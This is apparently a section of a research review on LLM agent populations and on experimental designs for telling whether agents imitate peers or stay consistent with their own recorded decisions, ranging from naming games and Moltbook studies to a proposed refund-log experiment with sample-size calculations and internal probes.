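Training data is another possible common cause, and researchers have argued about it most over a laboratory game. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, adapted the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. The program repeatedly paired agents at random, and each picked a name, such as F or J, from a list. In a typical version, each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the choices and payoffs from its own past rounds, but its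 prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a larger group. Whole groups still settled on one name.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, after a match, the program cut the agent's list of candidate names to the one that had matched, so they considered it trivial that agents used that name again. Second, and more generally, they argued that the models may have recognised the game from their training data, as models often do with conformity experiments. An outside observer could not distinguish a group that forms a convention from one that acts out the published result.

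To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many, though fewer, could also say how the whole group would end up. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words would not help much, because a model could still recognise the structure. An entirely new game might help, but researchers would also have to be able to learn something about human behaviour from it.

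Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that the models' knowledge would not have produced the result. When asked, every model they tested described the game as being against one opponent. The models recommended repeating a successful name, which works well with one opponent. In a large group, it can prevent agreement, because different pairs first match on different names and then keep using them. This also answers the objection about the program's rule.

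They also point out that a small minority that always used the rival name could overturn an established convention. Agents repeating an outcome they already knew would have kept the old convention.

This is good evidence against the claim that the models had memorised the outcome, because the agents' choices clearly depended on what had happened to them. It doesn't show where they learned to respond to a history in that way, but a likely source is general knowledge of coordination from training. If so, the record may have determined which name won but not the rule the agents followed in choosing it.

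The outcomes also show how much shared weights can matter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they already favoured "A" before playing, and the groups settled on "A", which requires no influence between agents. With only two names to choose from, groups chose M over Q in all 40 runs and X over Y in all 40, but F over J in only 24 of 40. The F and J result is the most informative, since a fixed preference would not make some groups agree on F and others on J.

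Flint Ashery and colleagues add that groups could consistently favour one name even when agents tested alone had no preference. They attribute this to interaction and the build-up of memory. The agents may still share a disposition that appears only after they have read a history. For example, if every copy is slightly quicker to give up Q than M after a failure, every group will end up with M.

The naming game also makes it hard to tell imitation from self-consistency. When an agent and its partner choose the same name, the agent's next move is the same whether it copies its partner or repeats itself. The two differ only after a mismatch, when the agent can keep its own name or switch to its partner's. Even then, agents earn points for matching, so a switch may be an attempt to match the next partner rather than imitation.

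### Inertia or convergence on Moltbook?

The wiki agents lasted only an hour or two. Accounts on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, stay active for weeks, so researchers can study whether contact with others changes an agent over time. Two large studies of this question seem to have opposite results.

| | Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet* |
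|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February 2026 | 27 January to 28 February 2026 |
| Posts | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
| Main comparison | An agent's posts before and after an event | Posts within the same community |
| Mass-produced posts | Removed if repeated over 1,000 times without variation | Kept |
| Conclusion | Strong inertia, little influence | Convergence on community norms |

Li and colleagues measured how similar posts were by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Agents changed little between the first and second halves of their posting history, and those that did change moved in different directions. The agents also did not move closer to the site's average post.

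To test for influence, the researchers compared an agent's 20 posts before each comment it made on somebody's post with its 20 posts afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the pattern was about the same for random posts from the same day. Votes had no visible effect either. An agent's next ten posts did not move towards its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones any more than when the researchers shuffled the votes.

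Feng and colleagues looked for norms within each of 189 communities. They grouped similar posts in each community and gave the ten most typical posts from each group to a language model, which judged whether those posts followed a clear norm. In 130 communities (69 per cent), the model judged that at least one group did.

These results are compatible, because the grouping does not measure change. Posts in a poetry community will resemble one another if agents with poetry in their instructions join it, even if none of them reads the others' posts. About 86 per cent of the agents in this dataset took part in only one community, so such sorting could be common. Calling the pattern "convergence" would require evidence that agents became more alike after they joined.

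Both conclusions could also hold if agents do influence one another. An agent might read a community's latest posts each time it writes and fit its own post to them. It would then match the community from the start, so its early and late posts would look alike. On the wiki, too, the match appeared in an agent's first edits and depended on recent text. The comparison of 20 posts before and after a comment would miss such a brief effect, because the other agent's post may have left the context long before the next 20 were finished. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence against lasting influence on what agents write about, but much weaker evidence against agents copying posts they have just read.

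Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 per cent of agents' comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent otherwise. The commenters may have taken their tone from the post, or the topic may have provoked both the poster and the commenters.

The two studies disagree more directly about votes. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post. If that post came at a random point, about half of an agent's posts would come after it. The actual share was about 60 per cent for the highest-rated agents and fell to about 35 per cent further down the ranking, so most agents show no increase. Feng and colleagues also found that posts became less similar to an agent's declared persona after its most popular post, but that similarity was already falling during agents' first week, and the study made no comparison with shuffled votes. The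 test by Li and colleagues is better, although it measures the content of posts and not their number.

Some of the disagreement comes from which agents the researchers studied. Li and colleagues needed at least ten posts from an agent to measure its change over time, and more to measure the effect of a comment, but the average agent in the larger dataset made seven. Frequent posters may change unusually little, perhaps because they run on a schedule with the same persona file each time.

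On 9 February, the day after the smaller dataset ends, agents published 356,389 posts in the fixed format of a token-trading scheme, 96 per cent of that day's posts. Such posts make up 57 per cent of the larger dataset. They form tight groups with a recognisable template, but they can't account for all the norms. By the published counts, at most 76 of the 189 communities could have contained them, so at least 54 communities had a clear norm without any token posts.

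The agents may not have copied the format of the many token posts from one another. Moltbook agents have human owners, and Feng and colleagues cite a separate analysis of posting times in which Ning Li found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. If thousands of owners gave their agents the same trading instructions, the posts would match even if no agent had read another's.

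## Which experiment would separate imitation from self-consistency, and why have few studies run it?

An experiment to separate imitation from self-consistency would give agents the same recorded decisions, attributed to the agent itself, to a peer, or to nobody. Most studies lack at least one of these conditions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues came closest in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They showed models their own earlier answer, hid it, or attributed it to another model.

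The table lists the explanations that nine studies rule out, either because the design excludes them or because the results contradict them.

| Study | Text alone | Stable disposition | Personalisation | Inference from others' information | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, search game | Open | Open | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| Jha and colleagues, slot machines | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
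| Hashemi and colleagues, song charts | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| Feng and colleagues, auctions | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Tian and colleagues, history swap | Open | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Yao and colleagues, refund precedents | Partly | Ruled out | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Chen, sharing points | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Open |
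| Soffer and colleagues, group labels | Mostly | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out for arbitrary groups | Ruled out |
| Kumaran and colleagues, own or other's answer | Mostly | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |

Stable disposition is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the experimenter only has to remove or change the record. In most rows, text and inference both remain possible explanations, because adding or editing a record usually changes both the words in the context and what an agent can learn from them. A study can therefore show that a record changed an agent's behaviour without showing why.

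Soffer and colleagues ruled out the most, but all their labels belonged to peers.

Kumaran and colleagues did include the model's own answer. In their main task, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw the question again with advice from a fictitious second model and gave a final answer. Averaged over several kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was still visible and 32.5 per cent when "xx" replaced it. The tendency to keep the visible answer disappeared when that answer was attributed to another model.

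That points to self-consistency, since a tendency to copy visible text should have appeared whichever name was attached to the answer. However, the model was answering the same question twice, and standing by an answer is different from deciding a new case the same way. It may also have had reason to give its own answer more weight than a stranger's. No version of the experiment showed the answer without a source, so the effect of the text alone remains unknown.

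### The same log under three names

The refund example can supply the missing versions. An agent has to decide a borderline request for Marlow's, one of the two clothes shops whose refunds its firm handles. Its context contains a log of three earlier decisions, and the experimenter varies four things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The agent itself, a peer, or nobody (sample text that no agent acted on) |
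| What the log shows | Three approvals or three denials |
| Which shop the decisions were for | Marlow's or Finch's |
| What the decider knew | The customer's message only, or also courier records that the current agent can't see |

Combining these gives 24 conditions, and running the agent without a log makes 25. The sample text also keeps the line about courier records, so that the words match. Reciprocity needs no separate condition, because neither agent has given the other anything.

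The log can stay word for word the same in every version if it always names "Agent B". The instructions say "You are Agent B, not Agent A" in the first version and "You are Agent A, not Agent B" in the second. Each name then appears as often in one version as in the other, unlike the group names in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. In a third version, a heading can present the log as sample text, and the first two can have headings of the same length.

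*Lost with a Map* (2026) describes an even stricter way to hold the text fixed. It uses pairs of conversations in which a customer makes a request, such as for a restaurant in one price range, and then changes their mind. The two conversations are identical until the last message, which either confirms the change or withdraws it. The first request has the same words and position in both conversations, but it is out of date if the change is confirmed and current if the change is withdrawn.

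In the refund test, researchers could likewise wait until after the log to tell the agent which name is its own. Most language models process text from left to right, so the agent would compute the same things while reading the log in both versions, and any later difference would have to come from the last line. However, the agent would read the log without knowing whose it was, which seldom happens in ordinary use and might weaken the effect of authorship.

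Take the logs of approvals for Marlow's, and let A be the approval rate. Three differences then define the main effects:

text effect = A(nobody) − A(no log)

self effect = A(agent itself) − A(nobody)

peer effect = A(peer) − A(nobody)

Suppose the agent approves 50 per cent of requests with no log, 62 per cent with the sample text, 70 per cent with its own log and 75 per cent with the peer's. (All the approval rates for this design are invented.) The text effect is 12 points (62 minus 50), the self effect is 8 (70 minus 62) and the peer effect is 13 (75 minus 62).

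Other patterns would point to other explanations:

| No log | Sample text | Own log | Peer's log | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | The log has no effect, so any match comes from a stable disposition |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | The text accounts for the whole rise |
| 50% | 62% | 62% | 75% | Only a peer's decision adds anything, as imitation predicts |
| 50% | 62% | 75% | 62% | Only the agent's own decision adds anything, as self-consistency predicts |
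| 50% | 62% | 75% | 75% | It matters that somebody decided, but perhaps not who, as with precedent |
| 50% | 62% | 55% | 75% | The agent follows the peer but holds back from repeating itself |

### When a peer effect is imitation

A peer effect of 13 points could still come from the peer's better information. Suppose the 75 per cent is an average of 66 per cent when the peer had read only the customer's message and 84 per cent when the peer had also checked the courier records. If the sample text gives 62 per cent in both cases, the peer effect is 4 points without the extra information and 22 with it. Most of the 13-point average would then come from inference, and only 4 points could be imitation.

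*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on people which shows that even those 4 points might have a sensible explanation. Groups of eight tried to guess whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. In each of 20 rounds, everyone guessed and then received a random draw from the urn, which matched its main colour 60 per cent of the time. In one version, people could see all the draws in their group. In another, they could also see everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no evidence, because they were based on draws that everyone could already see.

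People nevertheless guessed correctly more often when they could see others' guesses. They relied on those guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green draws were close, which made the majority harder to work out. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people benefited from others' work in combining the evidence.

This preregistered design is easy to adapt to refund requests. The experimenter shows the agent the courier records, then adds or leaves out the peer's decisions. If the agent still follows the peer more than it follows the sample text, the peer's private information can't be the reason. The agent may be using the peer's decision to check its own reasoning, so the test should include some requests that are easy to decide from the records. An agent that uses the peer only as a check should follow it less on those requests.

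The decisions for Finch's are used to test for personalisation, as in the earlier two-shop example. Each log for Finch's needs a separate comparison with sample text about that shop.

The denials show how much of the text effect comes from the recorded decisions and how much from having a log at all. Suppose sample approvals led to 62 per cent approval and sample denials to 42 per cent, an average of 52. If approvals and denials have equally strong effects, having a log would account for 2 of the 12 points and the decisions in it for the other 10. Yao and colleagues ran a similar check with a database search that returned no past cases. Approval was 53.6 per cent after the empty search and 55.6 per cent without a search, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

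Changing a single entry may not be enough. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that altering a model's earlier replies changed the outcome of a conversation, even after controlling for history length, but only at some positions in the conversation. An experimenter who edits only one refund decision might pick one that has no influence. The main comparison should therefore change all three decisions, and a follow-up could change them one at a time.

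### How many decisions the test needs

Comparing a peer's log with sample text takes far fewer decisions than comparing it with the agent's own log. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of independent decisions needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when no difference exists.

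| Comparison | Rates | Decisions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's log and no log | 75% and 50% | 55 |
| Peer's log and sample text | 75% and 62% | 200 |
| Own log and sample text | 70% and 62% | 550 |
| Peer's log and own log | 75% and 70% | 1,250 |

The number of decisions required may be one reason so few studies have gone beyond showing that a peer's log changes what an agent does. Fifty-five decisions per condition are enough to show that, but testing whether a peer's log affects the agent more than its own log does takes more than 20 times as many. Testing whether the peer effect depends on what the peer knew takes even more, because it involves four conditions instead of two and so needs about twice as many decisions in each to detect a difference of the same size.

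These numbers assume that every decision is independent. If the agent decides the same request ten times, the ten answers will tend to agree, so they contain less information than answers to ten different requests. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of decisions per request and r, from 0 to 1, measures how alike decisions on the same request are. With ten decisions per request and r at 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 200 decisions become 740, spread over 74 requests.

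Using every request in all the conditions helps because a request that is easy to approve raises all the rates together, but it doesn't help with requests on which the log has an unusually large or small effect. Yao and colleagues had 390 decisions per condition, six for each request. Their estimate of how much the recorded decisions raised DeepSeek's approval rate had a 95 per cent interval from 31 to 52 points. If the decisions had been independent, the interval would have been about 38 to 46. Repeating the same requests more often would have done little to narrow it, because the effect also varied between policies. Chen dealt with a similar problem by counting each society of eight agents as one observation, because its members shared a history.

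The compute required is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Twenty-five conditions with 1,250 decisions each come to 31,250 decisions, and six times as many would be 187,500. Chen's study used 3.3 million model calls.

Few studies have run this experiment, probably because researchers have been asking other questions. Studies of conformity usually adapt experiments on people, who can't easily be persuaded that they made a stranger's decision. Studies of inertia usually start from long tasks in which only one agent acts. Researchers in either area therefore have little reason to include both an agent's own record and another agent's in one experiment.

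With 25 conditions, a researcher could also find a striking difference by chance. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their measures, tests and standards of success before the main runs. A refund study could name three comparisons in advance: peer against sample text, own against sample text, and peer against own. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the required sample size by about a third.

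### What makes a decision the agent's own?

A recorded decision can be the agent's own because it is labeled as the agent's, because it appears in one of the model's turns, or because the model generated it. In ordinary use, a decision that meets one of these conditions usually meets all three, but an experimenter can construct one that meets only some.

| Stated author | Position | Who generated the text | What the case tests |
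|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Own turn | Same model | All three markers together |
| The agent | User's message | Another model | The label |
| None | Own turn | Another model | The position |
| None | User's message | Same model | Whether the model responds to its own output |
| A peer | Own turn | Same model | The label against the other two markers |

All these cases need the same baseline, an unlabelled log that another model wrote, placed in a user's message. The last row is particularly useful because if the agent treats the log in that row as it treats a peer's log in a user's message, the label has affected the agent more than the other markers have.

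Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied these markers separately and found that the stated label had little effect by itself. A refund test that changed only the label might therefore miss that a model treats its own turns differently. To conclude that a model lacks self-consistency, an experimenter would have to find no effect when all three markers agree.

Whether the model really generated a decision is the hardest marker to vary fairly, because the experimenter can't assign a decision at random and also let the model make it. Without random assignment, a stable disposition can look like self-consistency. The experimenter can get around this by using borderline requests, which the model approves in about half its runs. After collecting real approvals and real denials of the same request, the experimenter chooses at random which kind goes into the log.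 The experimenter can also show the same text in another run as a peer's decision.

This marker can only matter if the log includes the model's reasons or notes, because a bare "approved" would look the same whoever wrote it.

There is some evidence that models notice the difference between their own text and text written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own output after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one test, researchers tell the model in its instructions that there is a 50 per cent chance they wrote the beginning of its reply. The model answers a question and then judges whether they did. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks only afterwards whether someone inserted any of the model's earlier text, and accepts only "me" or "not me" as an answer.

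For refunds, the agent should be asked after it makes its decision, and about each entry separately, because a single "not me" doesn't show which entry it thought was planted.

### New words and new cases

Wording the new decision differently from the log would show how much each effect depends on repeating the recorded word. Each case in the log could end with "APPROVE" or "DENY", while the agent chooses between "release the payment" and "keep the payment". If the text effect shrank and the self and peer effects stayed the same, those two effects wouldn't depend on repetition. A model might still copy the meaning of "APPROVE", but it could do that equally well from the sample text, so subtracting the sample-text rate should remove this influence too.

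The experiment also needs to test several wordings of the rest of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the point-sharing task in plain prose, the effect of a live history on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. A self effect found with only one wording could likewise disappear under another.

Changing the case tests whether a recorded decision affects requests of a different kind. For example, the log might concern late returns, while the new request concerns a coat that arrived torn. A rise in approvals would suggest copying or general leniency rather than reliance on precedent.

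This test may need a very large sample. The effect of recorded decisions shrank to about a fifth of its size when Yao and colleagues took the precedents from another request. If the peer effect shrank as much, it would fall from 13 points to less than three, and the experimenter would need roughly 25 times as many decisions to detect it.

The design can also include the earlier test of form, with half the logs showing customers identified by email address and half by order number. The agent would have to use the payment tool before deciding on the refund, so every run would measure both its choice of method and its decision. Suppose the agent uses the method in the log more often when a peer used it than when the log shows that the agent did or that nobody did. Precedent and the shop's preferences would explain that poorly. The agent might still assume that its colleague knew which method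 was more reliable, so the instructions should say that both always work.

### Looking for the source inside the model

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between reading its own log and reading a peer's. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the log's source from that activity. If good probes found no difference, the source would be unlikely to have a real effect.

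A probe for "the assistant said this" could miss a signal that means "the current speaker said this". *Slot Machines* (2026) describes how a model uses separate internal "slots" to keep track of several people or things mentioned in a conversation. When the user and the assistant took turns describing them, one slot represented what the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that was the user or the assistant. No slot belonged permanently to the assistant. The most useful place to probe is the point where the agent is about to write its decision.

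A successful probe shows that the model encodes whose log it is reading, but the model may not use that information. To find out, the experimenter has to change the signal inside the model. If approval of the agent's own log rose from 70 towards 75 per cent when its signal was replaced with that of a peer's log, the signal would be part of the cause of the difference in approval.

Even harmless extra text in one version of a refund log could hide a real effect of the source. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* examined an internal signal for a source's authority, which probes could detect in questions about both states and countries. Once the prompt also contained redundant instructions, the signal taken from one kind of question had essentially no effect on answers to the other. Those instructions also shrank the effect of authority on behaviour, from 0.45 to 0.12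 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

The signal may also differ from task to task. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found that the edits that changed a model's behaviour also left measurable internal differences, but these differences depended on the task. A probe trained on refunds would therefore need testing on another task, such as insurance claims, before anyone called it a general marker of the agent's own actions.

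### What could still go wrong

The most serious threat is that agents may not believe the label, and they probably doubt a self label more often than a peer label. An agent has little reason to doubt a log of a colleague's decisions, but an agent told that it made three decisions may find no trace of having made them. Suppose the self and peer effects are both 13 points among agents that believe the label, and that all agents believe the peer label but only 62 per cent believe the self label. If the rest respond as they would to sample text, the measured self effect is about 8 points, and the apparent preference for peers comes entirely from disbelief.

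After each agent decides, the experimenter should ask it who made the earlier decisions. It is safer to keep agents that answer wrongly in the main comparison, because an agent inclined to refuse refunds may be especially likely to deny that it approved three. Removing such agents would leave a more lenient group in the own-log condition, and a stable disposition could again explain the rise in approvals. The experimenter should report the share of agents whose answers matched each label alongside the main comparison.

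The answers may be unreliable too. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares what models represent internally about a text's authorship with what they answer when asked. It studies whether models can tell if a human or an AI wrote a text, rather than whether they recognize their own. But it cites earlier findings that models judge authorship poorly when asked directly, and that their errors lean in a direction that varies by model. A model that wrongly answers "Agent B decided" may still represent the log internally as its own, so probing its internal representations would be a useful second check.

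Agents may also recognise the experiment, as models often did in the PIMMUR audit. Each agent sees only one version of the log, so it can't notice that the name changes between versions. The sample text is the most likely to reveal the test, since real refund queues seldom contain examples that nobody acted on. The experimenter could run the whole design once with plain instructions and once with ordinary working material around the log, such as other requests and staff messages. If the self and peer effects were similar in both runs, recognition would be a less likely cause of them.

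Finally, models differ so much that an average can mislead. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B followed unlabelled peers to a wrong answer in 40.8 per cent of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. It was also unusual in conforming less whenever the peers had a group label. When Llama was excluded, models followed peers from their own model family 4.4 points more often than unlabelled peers, a statistically reliable difference. When it was included, the difference could have been due to chance.

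A study therefore needs enough decisions from each model to measure that model's result separately. To generalise to models outside the study, researchers should treat the number of models as the sample size, because another thousand decisions by the same model would add almost no information about other models.
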